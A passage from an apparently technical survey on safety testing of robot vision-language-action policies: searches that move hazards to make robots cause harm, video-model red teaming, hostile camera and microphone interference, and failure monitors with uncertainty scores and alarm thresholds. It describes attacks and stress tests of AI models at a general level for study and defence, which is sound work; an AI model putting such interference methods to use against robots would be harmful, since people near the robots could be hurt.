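The step $\alpha$ is 1 cm, and the program halves it if the hazard would overlap another object. The search stops at the first harmful rollout or after ten moves. The search uses only the path of the hand, so it works on a policy whose internals are hidden.

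Zhang and colleagues count three forms of harm. On average across six VLAs, the search produced a single dangerous event in more than 95% of cases, a dangerous action repeated too often in 88.9%, and a dangerous event following a particular earlier one in 66.1%. The table gives the overall results for each model. The middle column comes from a separate experiment that reran the final scenes on the same model the search had adapted them for.

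| Model | Harm during the search | Harm in one run of the final scene | Task success with the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 45.9% | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 70.5% | 44.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 64.3% | 48.4% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 69.5% | 45.3% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 57.8% | 54.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |

The success rates in the first column, the main result, are higher than the risk in any one run, because the search has up to ten more chances after the first rollout and stops at the first harmful one. For π0.5, a single run of the final scene caused harm 59.3% of the time, and at least one of five runs did so 87.7% of the time. Moving the hazard contributed little for this model, since a single run already caused harm 57.0% of the time with the hazard in its first position, so much of the 95.5% seems to come from repeated attempts. A rate of 59.3%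 is still alarming for scenes that differ from normal ones by a single object.

More capable models did more harm. OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds in 97.1% of ordinary rollouts, caused harm much more often than OpenVLA, which succeeds in 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following may make unsafe behaviour more likely. The result could also arise because an arm that reliably reaches its target also reliably passes through the hazard's location. Most of the harmful rollouts completed the task or at least involved one of its objects, so the robots in them were not moving at random. LIBERO's success check would have counted many of the harmful rollouts as successes.

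It is less certain that the task stayed possible. In one of the ten groups of scenes, none of the six models completed it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a safe solution must remain because only the hazard moves, but they don't report a demonstration in those scenes. A recording of a person steering the arm safely through each scene would show that the task was possible.

In the hardware test, π0 and π0.5 controlled a Franka arm that put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, and they succeeded over 90% of the time under normal conditions. The experimenters then laid a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's route. The robot picked up the knife in two of the tasks and knocked over cups in two, and it did so in more than 80% of the ten trials per task. This confirms that the policies disregard such hazards outside the simulator. It doesn't validate the search's fine adjustments,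 because the experimenters seem to have placed the hazards by hand.

### The border between success and failure

A tester can map the boundary between success and failure instead of looking for the worst scene. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) did this for a scripted program that picks up and places objects. The settings it varied included the object's weight, friction and size, the number of obstacles, and errors in the joint positions.

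In the first stage, Kim ran 10,000 simulated trials with a Franka arm, spread evenly over the settings, and another 10,000 with a UR5e arm. The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of its trials. Kim then divided each setting's range into ten parts, kept the parts with success rates between 30% and 70%, and ran 10,000 more Franka trials within them. Trials near the border between success and failure give the most information about where it lies.

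A simple statistical model then predicted failure from the settings. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, rose from 0.754 to 0.780 with the second stage. Part of this modest gain may come from differences in the test data, since Kim evaluated the higher figure on the combined trials and the lower one on the first stage alone. The second stage covered 31.1% of the border zone, less than the roughly 40% Kim expected from even sampling within the narrowed ranges.

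For friction $\mu$ and mass $m$ in kilograms, the fitted border, where half the trials succeed, is

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

An object needs more friction than this for the arm to succeed more than half the time. The formula gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram object, but Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier one. Anyone who wanted to turn the border into a weight limit would need to resolve this discrepancy and then test the limit on a real arm, which Kim has not yet done.

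A robot arm that fails less often isn't necessarily safer. With slippery objects, the most common failure was running out of time, which accounted for about 40% of failures. At the highest friction levels the arm failed less often, but 42.8% of the remaining failures were collisions. A map of success rates alone would mark this high-friction region as the best place to work and would not show the collisions.

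Kim's results also show how much a fixed list of tests can miss. A scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios on the list, although the scripted program had failed in two-thirds of the evenly spread trials with the same type of arm. Seven VLAs failed all 68, including a version of GR00T N1.6 that succeeded in 97.65% of rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial. Kim concludes that benchmark scores don't predict readiness for industry. That may well be true, but failure in even the easiest scenarios could also come from a mismatch between the simulators' cameras or in how movements were converted from one simulator to the other. The scripted controller's success doesn't rule this out, since such a program can work without camera images. And if a policy fails in every scenario, there is no border between success and failure for a search to find.

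### Predictions from edited photographs

Physics simulators need a digital model of every object, and their images rarely look exactly like those from the robot's cameras. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from photographs of normal runs. An image editor changes one thing in each photograph, such as the lighting or the colour of the table, or adds a person nearby. A vision-language model chooses the best of four edits, or rejects them all if none matches the requested change.

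The method then estimates how unfamiliar each edited image looks to the policy. A policy turns every image into a list of numbers before it chooses a movement, and images that it treats alike get similar lists. The unfamiliarity score $s(o)$ of an image $o$ is its average distance from the most similar training images, measured between these lists. If $S_f$ is the set of images edited to show change $f$, the predicted success rate is

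$$\hat{R}_f = 1 - \frac{\text{number of images in } S_f \text{ with } s(o) > \tau}{|S_f|}$$

The method sets the threshold $\tau$ using normal images. Both policies in the study succeeded in about 65% of normal trials, so $\tau$ is the score that about 35% of normal images exceed. If 90 of 100 edited images exceed it, the method predicts 10% success without running the robot.

Majumdar and colleagues compared these predictions with more than 500 grasping trials on a real arm, which tested two policies under 12 changes. The predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the changes by difficulty. The method correctly predicted that a different table height would lower the first policy's success rate far more than a person standing close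 by. In the real trials, that policy's success rate fell to about 10% with the different table height and barely changed when a person stood nearby.

They describe an error of 19 points as roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials per change. That seems to overstate the effect of chance, which would give an average error of at most about 9 points with that many trials. Chance could therefore account for nearly all of the first policy's error but only about half of the second's.

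The method's main weakness is probably its assumption that unfamiliar scenes cause failure. A policy may cope with a strange tablecloth, or fail in a scene that looks normal. The method also examines only the first moment of a run, so it can't predict a slip or an obstacle that appears later, and it can't detect a change that isn't visible in the image, such as a heavier object. The editing seems to be a smaller problem, because the average errors were 20 and 21 points even when Majumdar and colleagues used real photographs of the changed scenes, though with fewer images.

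Even with these errors, the predictions were good enough to guide training. The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst. Success in those conditions rose to two to seven times its earlier level, and it also improved under lights and backgrounds for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

The method also has a limitation for safety. In the example of the person by the table, it predicts whether the robot will still grasp the object, but not whether the arm will touch the person.

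### A video model plays out the danger

To predict contact, a test has to follow the robot's movements through the whole scene. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025) does this with Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator. Researchers at the company trained Veo further on robot recordings, so that it could take the current camera images and a series of planned arm positions and generate the images that would follow. The policy receives these images as if they came from its cameras and plans its next movements, and this loop continues for eight seconds.

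The first test of the method used ordinary tasks and eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. Each version was tested on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in generated video and in reality. The video model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

They then used an image editor to change the overhead view, for example by adding a soft toy or replacing a familiar object, and a version of Veo to generate matching views for the other three cameras. To check the predictions, they rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that added toys would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it is based on only a few kinds of change, and predicted success was again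 too low. The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, an object from its training.

Across all these checks, the researchers ran more than 1,600 real trials. The search for dangerous behaviour came after them. The researchers generated scenes and requests, and used a language model to keep those with a hazard that the robot could recognise only by combining the image with the request. They left out plainly dangerous orders, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without simulating any movement. (Whether a robot should refuse an unsafe request is a separate test.)

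In one scene, a red block lay beside a person's hand, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper moved towards the block and touched the hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were still on it. The researchers rebuilt such scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

The rebuilt scenes are strong evidence that the policy has these weaknesses, and finding them didn't require anyone to put a hand near a moving robot. But Choromanski and colleagues report examples, not a rate. They don't state how many scenes they tried, how many predicted dangers failed to appear on the real robot, or how many real dangers the video model missed. The last number matters most for safety and is the hardest to get, because it requires real tests of scenes that looked safe in the video.

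### Where generated video gets contact wrong

A physics simulator calculates contact forces, if imperfectly, while a video model only generates images that resemble what usually follows. Choromanski and colleagues found that the video model still reproduces contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video they show, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another one. Even a perfect video would show that the gripper reached the hand, but not how hard it pressed.

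Video models can also show failures as successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated videos with a physics simulator on 240 recorded movement sequences from four VLAs. The standard model often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp, and it overestimated success most for policies that rarely succeed. A model trained to follow the commanded movements more faithfully reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The standard model's overestimates are worse for a safety test than Veo's underestimates because they hide the failures the tester is looking for.

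Newer models match average success rates very closely. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted and real success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983, based on 90 sessions each. But the model received each policy's recorded movements, so the policies never had to react to generated images. A search through edited scenes has no such recordings, so the policy must react to generated images, and small errors in them can change how it moves.

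A robot's average success rate also gives little information about how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested how well six video models reproduce the type and stage of real failures on a G1 robot. The most accurate model for sweeping up rubbish was not the most accurate for collecting clothes, so a tester can't assume that a model validated on one task will work for another.

A search makes these problems worse, because it looks for extreme results, and a video model's mistakes can look extreme. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new situations or benefits from an error in the video. *StressDream* (2026) steers the video towards a failure described in words, with a constraint that keeps the video plausible. This can reveal dangers that ordinary generation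 misses, but a steered video shows only what is possible according to the model, so each predicted danger still needs a check with props or in a physics simulator.

### Hostile interference with sensors

People can also cause failures on purpose, by interfering with a robot's cameras or microphone from outside. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four VLAs that controlled a real arm, with ten trials per policy for each type of interference. Together, the policies succeeded in 33 of 40 trials without interference, 12 of 240 with camera interference, and 31 of 80 with microphone interference. Some failures were physically dangerous, including dropped objects and collisions.

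Lu and colleagues had first tested simulated interference on LIBERO, and they describe those results as closely aligned with the ones from the real arm. Both sets show that the policies are vulnerable, but the effect was much larger on the real arm. Under the strongest simulated camera interference, π0-FAST succeeded in an average of 87% of rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial. On the real arm, it failed in all 60 trials with camera interference. The tasks and training data also differed, so the simulation may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, a robot that tolerates simulated interference could fail under real interference.

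### What a search can prove

If a search finds a failure and someone then reproduces it, this proves that the policy has a weakness. Reproduction is essential because a search selects bad results, and some of them are bad luck. Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time in each of 800 scenes, and the tester runs each scene four times. In about 42 scenes, the policy will fail at least twice and appear to have a failure rate of 50% or more.

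For the scenes a search finds, the failure rate measured during the search is too high, and only new rollouts can correct it. In Zhao and colleagues' results, every scene that counted as a find had at least one failure in four rollouts, so none had a success rate above 75% during the search. When they ran π0.5 again in the scenes found by random sampling near the defaults, it succeeded 77.4% of the time.

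A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. It may have varied the wrong things, used a poor score or stopped too soon. Sampling scenes evenly found no useful scene for π0-FAST in 3,200 rollouts, whereas other methods found hundreds in the same number. RedVLA moves a single object, so it cannot reveal that a robot becomes dangerous when its commands arrive late. The rule of three doesn't apply to search rollouts either, because they are not independent samples of ordinary use. A thousand of them without a failure don't show that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

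A successful search also does not show how often the robot will fail in use, because that depends on how common the dangerous scenes are. If a robot causes harm in 59% of runs with a knife in its path, it will cause such harm in about six of every 10,000 tasks if one task in a thousand has such a knife, and in about six of every 100 if one task in ten does. Importance sampling could correct for this, but it requires records of how common each scene is where the robot works.

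A policy trained to fix the failures that one search found still needs testing with another. After π0.5 trained on its own successes in Q-DEG's scenes, its success rate rose from 38.0% to 81.8% in similar scenes held out of training, but only from 55.0% to 58.0% in scenes from the search that only maximised failure. A tester who repeated only the Q-DEG search would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

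## Can a failure be seen coming?

No set of tests finds every failure, so some will first occur while the robot is in use. Engineers can prepare for them with a monitor, which computes a warning score during each rollout and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. To be useful, the alarm must come in the rollouts that are going to fail, and early enough for the robot to respond.

### Missing experience and plain chance

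A policy can be unsure for two reasons. Suppose a robot can grasp a soup tin equally well from the left or the right, and the people who recorded the demonstrations did both. The policy's movements will then vary from one attempt to the next, and more recordings won't change that. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose instead that the tin is lying on its side, which no demonstration showed. Many behaviours would be consistent with the training data, and most may be wrong. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a few demonstrations with fallen tins would reduce it.

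Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, separate the two with a standard identity. For a movement $a$, an observation $x$, training data $D$ and policy weights $\theta$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, \theta)\right]$$

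The first term is the aleatoric part, the spread of movements that a single policy produces. The second is the epistemic part, the spread between the average movements of different policies that all fit the data. With the upright tin, every policy goes left half the time and right half the time, so the first term is large and the second is close to zero. With the fallen tin, each policy may make the same movement every time, but that movement differs from policy to policy.

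A monitor that runs one policy several times and measures how much its movements vary therefore mostly detects the first term. It can raise a false alarm when the policy varies between two good grasps and miss a failure when the policy makes the same mistake every time.

### Where a warning can come from

One signal is disagreement between policies. Engineers train two or more policies on the same data from different random starting weights and measure how far their planned movements differ. This follows the identity closely, but it requires training and running a second large model. Lee and Har avoid the extra training by making small random changes to the weights of one policy. They compare the original with four altered copies, starting all five from the same random numbers so that only the weights differ, and use the variance of the planned movements as the score. The robot executes only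 the original's plan.

Another signal is distance from the training examples, which Majumdar and colleagues measured on edited photographs before running the robot. A monitor measures this distance during the rollout by comparing the policy's current internal state (the numbers it computes from its images, instruction and joint readings) with states from the demonstrations.

A policy's successive plans can also contradict each other, which may mean it has lost track of the task. Consecutive action chunks overlap in time, so the old chunk might take the hand to the left of the tin at the same moment that the new one takes it to the right. A method called STAC checks for this by sampling up to 256 chunks at every step and comparing them with the previous batch.

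Engineers can train a small network on the policy's internal states to predict failure. Unlike a simple measure of distance from the training data, the network can learn which unfamiliar states lead to failure, but it usually needs recordings of failures to train on.

### The kernel-variance score

In October 2026, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, introduced a distance score that needs neither a second policy nor recorded failures. It first measures the similarity of two internal states $z$ and $z'$:

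$$k(z, z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

This is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length $\ell$. For a new state $z$ and the training states $Z$, the score is

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z, Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z, z)$$

The score is 1 minus the support that the training examples give the new state. The term $k(z,Z)$ lists the new state's similarity to each training state. The matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the training states, so that two nearly identical demonstrations don't count as twice the evidence. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable ($I$ is the identity matrix).

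Suppose each internal state is a single number, the training states are 0 and 2, $\ell = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$. The similarity between the two training states is 0.135. A new state at 1 has a similarity of 0.607 to each of them, so its score is $1 - 2 \times 0.607^2 / (1 + 0.135 + 0.001) = 0.35$. The table adds three other states.

| New state | Similarity to 0 | Similarity to 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
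| 0 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 1.00 |

States 1 and 3 are equally far from the nearest training example, but state 1 gets a lower score because it has an example on each side. Recording a demonstration at 3 would lower the score there to about 0.001. This is how epistemic uncertainty should behave. However, the score does not depend on whether any rollout succeeded, and it is only as good as the policy's internal states. If the policy represents upright and fallen tins in almost the same way, a fallen tin will get a low score even if the training examples include only upright ones.

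Keller and colleagues attached two such scores, which they call heads, to SmolVLA. The context head uses the policy's processed images, instruction and joint readings, and the decoder head uses a state from just before the policy outputs its movements. Scoring 500 starting scenes took 0.8 minutes of computing time with the context head, 8.9 minutes with the decoder head, and 38.8 minutes with the disagreement between two policies.

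### How to judge an alarm

The hit rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it does. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%.

These figures all depend on the threshold. AUROC, which Kim reported as AUC, summarises every possible threshold. It is the area under a curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. This area equals the share of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the higher score, so a score that is no better than chance gets 0.5. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and two successes score 0.5 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

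Neither measure shows how many alarms would be false in use. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful rollouts. If the policy fails in 50 of 1,000 rollouts, the monitor raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If the policy fails in only ten, the monitor raises eight correct alarms and 99 false ones, and an operator would soon learn to ignore all of them. A policy that fails less often therefore needs a monitor with a lower false-alarm rate.

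An alarm raised after a robot has dropped a glass still counts as a correct detection, so timing needs its own measure. Some studies report the number of seconds between the alarm and the start of the failure, as judged by a person watching the recording. Rollout length can also distort the results, because failed rollouts often continue to the time limit and so have more chances to produce a high score than successful ones that end early.

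### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a target false-alarm rate, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. In the version that Lee and Har use, the steps are:

1. Choose the acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$.
2. Run the robot under normal conditions and collect $N$ successful rollouts that played no part in building the monitor.
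3. Note the highest score in each of these rollouts and sort the results from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest, where $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In use, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

If nine successful rollouts have highest scores of 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40, and the acceptable false-alarm rate is 20%, then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$ and the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.31. The highest score of a tenth successful rollout from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. Two of those places are above 0.31, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%.

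A 5% rate requires at least 19 rollouts. With nine, $k$ would be 10, which is more than the number of scores. Lee and Har used 50 rollouts for each set of simulated tasks, which puts the threshold at the second-highest score. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 50 rollouts, about one set in 20 would produce a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 9%.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that scores rollouts at random can satisfy it and still miss nearly every failure. A monitor is most needed when conditions differ from those in the calibration rollouts, but the guarantee no longer holds then, because a new rollout is not equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

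Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, saw this happen on a two-armed robot. They set thresholds with ordinary towels, then tested the robot on a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or on a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With most scores, the monitor flagged most rollouts, and in some tests it flagged nearly all the successful ones. The successes were often slow and jerky, so they scored higher than normal successes. New thresholds from successful rollouts in the changed conditions worked better, but an engineer can collect such rollouts only for changes known in advance.

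### What the detectors achieved

Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful rollouts. They compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, with 2,000 rollouts per simulated task and 50 per real one. The alarm threshold varies during a rollout because a score may normally rise during a grasp. The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages seem to use the best score in each setting, so an engineer choosing one score beforehand should expect lower accuracy. The most consistent score measured how unlikely each new observation was under a model of observations from successful rollouts. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which usually raised its alarms after a successful rollout would have finished.

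A detector that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure is better suited to a robot with one task than to a VLA, which people may give new tasks every day. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a small network on a VLA's internal states from successful and failed rollouts of several tasks, then tested it on others. Across four combinations of policy and simulator, the two versions of the network had average AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 on the new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best distance score. Scores based on the probabilities that a VLA assigns to its own outputs did little better than chance. On a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, one version did best and the other did about as well as the best distance score.

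*SAFE* labels every step of a failed rollout as failing, including the normal part before anything goes wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the network so that the highest failure score in a failed rollout exceeds the highest in a successful one, and so that scores stay high after their sharpest rise, which means nobody has to mark when the failure began. On new tasks with a real arm, its balanced accuracy was 91% for handling cubes and 97% for kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for the better version of *SAFE*. These figures are averages over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, which would be too high for a robot that rarely fails.

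Lee and Har tested their altered copies of π0.5 in 6,000 simulated rollouts with moved objects, new surroundings or altered objects. The copies had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for sampling several movements from the unaltered policy. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty, though another score based on sampled movements reached 0.843. On a real arm that had trained with a green cup and had to pick up a black one, a learned novelty score reached 0.948 and the altered copies 0.862, although the novelty score had averaged only 0.736 in simulation. The real-arm test had 20 failures and 30 successes, so chance could explain the gap between the two methods there.

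Lee and Har's method needs no training, but the size of its random weight changes has to be tuned. The best size was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the real-arm value using ten recorded failures.

### Seconds of warning

Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, built the warning into the policy. LM-X is a VLA that predicts each movement and how large its error is likely to be. Training penalizes a large error less if the model predicted it, but also penalizes predicting large errors everywhere. The alarm responds to a rapid rise in the predicted error, so a task that is difficult throughout doesn't trigger it constantly. To trigger the alarm, the rise has to exceed a threshold three times in a row.

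The researchers set the alarm threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 10% on successful rollouts, then measured the warning time in ten failures on each of seven real tasks. The alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before the failure began, with task averages from 1.39 to 1.85 seconds. Without its pretraining on more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, the same design gave 0.93 seconds of warning.

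In the soup example with one-second action chunks, the robot took 1.2 seconds to respond to a slip. The average warning of 1.54 seconds would leave that robot about a third of a second to spare, or more if the alarm could interrupt the chunk. The average also doesn't show how many failures came with a much shorter warning or none. Lou and colleagues say their signal does not isolate epistemic uncertainty, so a high value may mean that the movement is delicate rather than that the situation is new. In one precision task, the warning came on while the robot aimed at a part, came on again as it began to insert the part, and cleared once the part was in place.

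### When a car's stated reasons change

Some driving models explain their plans in words, which gives a monitor another thing to check. Alpamayo R1, a driving model from Nvidia, plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation, such as that it is slowing down because the car ahead is braking. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran it on 1,996 recorded scenarios, first with clean camera images and then with eight sensor faults: darkness, excess brightness, light fog, heavy fog and four levels of noise. They used the same random seed each time and counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed.

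The faulty images moved the planned path by an average of 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same and 21.8 metres, 5.3 times as far, when it changed. These figures compare the model's two plans with each other, not with the path the car should have taken. The paper's formula combines the differences at all 64 points of the path, so the typical gap at each point is about 0.5 metres when the reason stayed the same and 2.7 metres when it changed.

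The average error against the recorded path rose much less, from 2.00 metres with clean images to 2.30 metres under the strongest noise. Darkness changed 39% of the reasons but added only 0.05 metres of error. A changed reason is therefore good evidence that the fault has affected the plan, but weaker evidence that the new plan is worse. Detecting the change also requires a clean image of the same moment, which a car in real fog doesn't have.

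### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

Most of these signals detect unusual inputs or hesitation, and a policy may handle an unusual input well. Keller and colleagues tested this by changing one thing at a time in LIBERO scenes. Mild image noise raised the score of a head that read only the wrist camera, with an AUROC of 0.82 for telling noisy images from clean ones, but it caused no observed loss of success. The decoder head's score detected a single typing error in the instruction almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97. Changes that were easier to detect usually did more harm, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But among changes that the decoder head detected almost perfectly, the loss of success ranged from less than 20 percentage points to complete failure.

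The opposite mistake, missing a harmful fault, is more dangerous. When the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 cm, the context head's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the decoder head's was 0.62. In LIBERO-MOR, random errors of about this size in the same reading were among the most harmful faults. A head that used only the robot's joint and hand readings detected the error every time. Separate heads for each input could therefore catch faults that a combined score misses, and show a technician which sensor to check.

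Common tests can hide these weaknesses because an uncertainty score can do well on them mostly by telling hard tasks from easy ones. Keller and colleagues showed this with a referral test on LIBERO-Long. For each of 500 starting scenes, they ran SmolVLA and a stronger policy, the supervisor, three times each. They calculated how much success would improve if the scenes with the highest uncertainty went to the supervisor. The result is 0 if the score does no better than random referral, and 1 if it does as well as referral by someone who knew the outcomes in advance.

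| Scenes ranked by | All tasks together | Within each task |
|---|---|---|
| Context head | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Decoder head | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | 0 |

Counting a task's demonstrations predicted failure as well as any uncertainty score did. At the start of the experiment, SmolVLA had demonstrations for three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of rollouts on those and almost always failed on the other seven. A score could therefore do well by separating these two groups of tasks, even if it couldn't tell which scenes within a task were difficult. The count is useless for a new task or a changed scene, so a score that detects situations the demonstrations don't cover still has some value.

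*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) found the same weakness in other detectors. It calculated AUROC separately for each task and then averaged the results, so a detector gets no credit for recognising that a task is hard. The table shows the results for π0 on tasks the detectors were not trained on.

| Detector | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
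| *SAFE*, without memory | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| *SAFE*, with memory | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Lyu and colleagues' distance score | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

All four did well on LIBERO-Object but were close to chance on LIBERO-Spatial. Some of these values are noisy, since π0 failed in only about nine of 50 rollouts per task on LIBERO-Goal. The distance score did better on a real arm, with an AUROC of 0.91 over 240 rollouts. At the edge of the arm's reach, the unmonitored robot always triggered its protective stop. The alarm came before the stop in 16 of 20 trials there.

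Failures are hard to predict partly because repeated runs of the same scene can end differently. After SmolVLA received extra demonstrations, these differences between runs accounted for 44% of the variation in its outcomes. A score based only on the starting scene cannot predict that part.

Keller and colleagues propose four changes to how researchers test uncertainty scores. They say researchers should include a simple reference in every test, such as the number of demonstrations, and report results within tasks separately from results across tasks. Researchers should also repeat each scene to measure how much of the result is due to chance, and include changes known to affect success within a task, like those in LIBERO-Plus.

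They tested this themselves with 12 altered versions of each scene, including rephrased instructions, a blank wrist camera and a partly hidden target. Within-task referral scores rose to 0.46 for the decoder head and 0.40 for both the context head and two-policy disagreement. The benefit of handing over depended on how well the supervisor handled the change. With a blank wrist camera, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of rollouts and SmolVLA in none, but with a partly hidden target the supervisor did 9 points worse than SmolVLA, so handing over reduced success. The supervisor had also trained on the same kinds of changes, so the test does not show whether referral would help with a fault new to both policies.

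## Does the robot slow, pause, ask or refuse?

An alarm helps only if the robot responds safely and in time. LM-X's average warning of 1.54 seconds is enough for an arm that can stop within half a second, but too short for one that must first finish a two-second action chunk. The right response also depends on the problem. A robot that has lost sight of the soup tin can wait, and one that can't tell which tin its owner means can ask. If its hand is moving towards someone's face, it has to stop or pull back at once.

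### How far the robot travels before it stops

Between the appearance of a hazard and the start of braking, the robot keeps moving at its current speed $v$. If this delay lasts a time $T$ and the robot then brakes at a constant rate $a$, it travels

$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 200 ms to respond and brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 0.20 metres before it starts braking and another 0.25 metres while braking, or 0.45 metres in all. The table also shows the effects of halving the speed and of the 1.2-second delay from the earlier slipping-tin example.

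| Speed | Delay | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 0.45 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.10 m | 0.06 m | 0.16 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.2 s | 1.20 m | 0.25 m | 1.45 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.60 m | 0.06 m | 0.66 m |

Halving the speed halves the distance the robot travels before it brakes and quarters the distance it travels while braking. The total falls by nearly two-thirds with the short delay, but by only a little more than half with the long delay, because the robot then covers most of the distance before it brakes.

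The monitor adds to the delay. Wu and colleagues' event detector, for example, needs two high scores in a row. At 15 comparisons a second, the second score comes at least 67 ms after the first, and at 1 m/s the robot moves about 7 cm in that time. Requiring several high scores prevents some false alarms but lengthens the stopping distance.

The robot in the first row takes 0.7 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.05 metres in that time. With the robot's own stopping distance included, the two need to be at least 1.5 metres apart when the hazard arises. At half the speed, the robot stops in 0.45 seconds and the necessary gap shrinks to 0.84 metres.

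The main reason to slow down before the monitor is sure of a problem is that a slower robot needs much less room to stop. A weak warning could halve the speed, and a strong one could then stop the robot. However, a learned policy may do worse at speeds its demonstrations didn't include, so testers should also measure its success rate at the reduced speed.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Stopping has a cost, even if it is only a minute of lost work. If $p$ is the chance that the robot will fail if it continues, $C_f$ is the cost of that failure and $C_s$ is the cost of stopping, then stopping pays when

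$$p\,C_f > C_s$$

Suppose spilled soup takes five minutes to clean up and stopping delays the task by one minute. The robot should stop when the chance of a spill is above 20%. Slowing down causes a shorter delay than stopping, so it can be worthwhile at a lower chance of a spill.

The rule assumes that stopping always prevents the failure. If stopping works only half the time, the chance of a spill has to exceed 40% to justify stopping. If stopping could cause harm, $C_s$ should include the expected harm.

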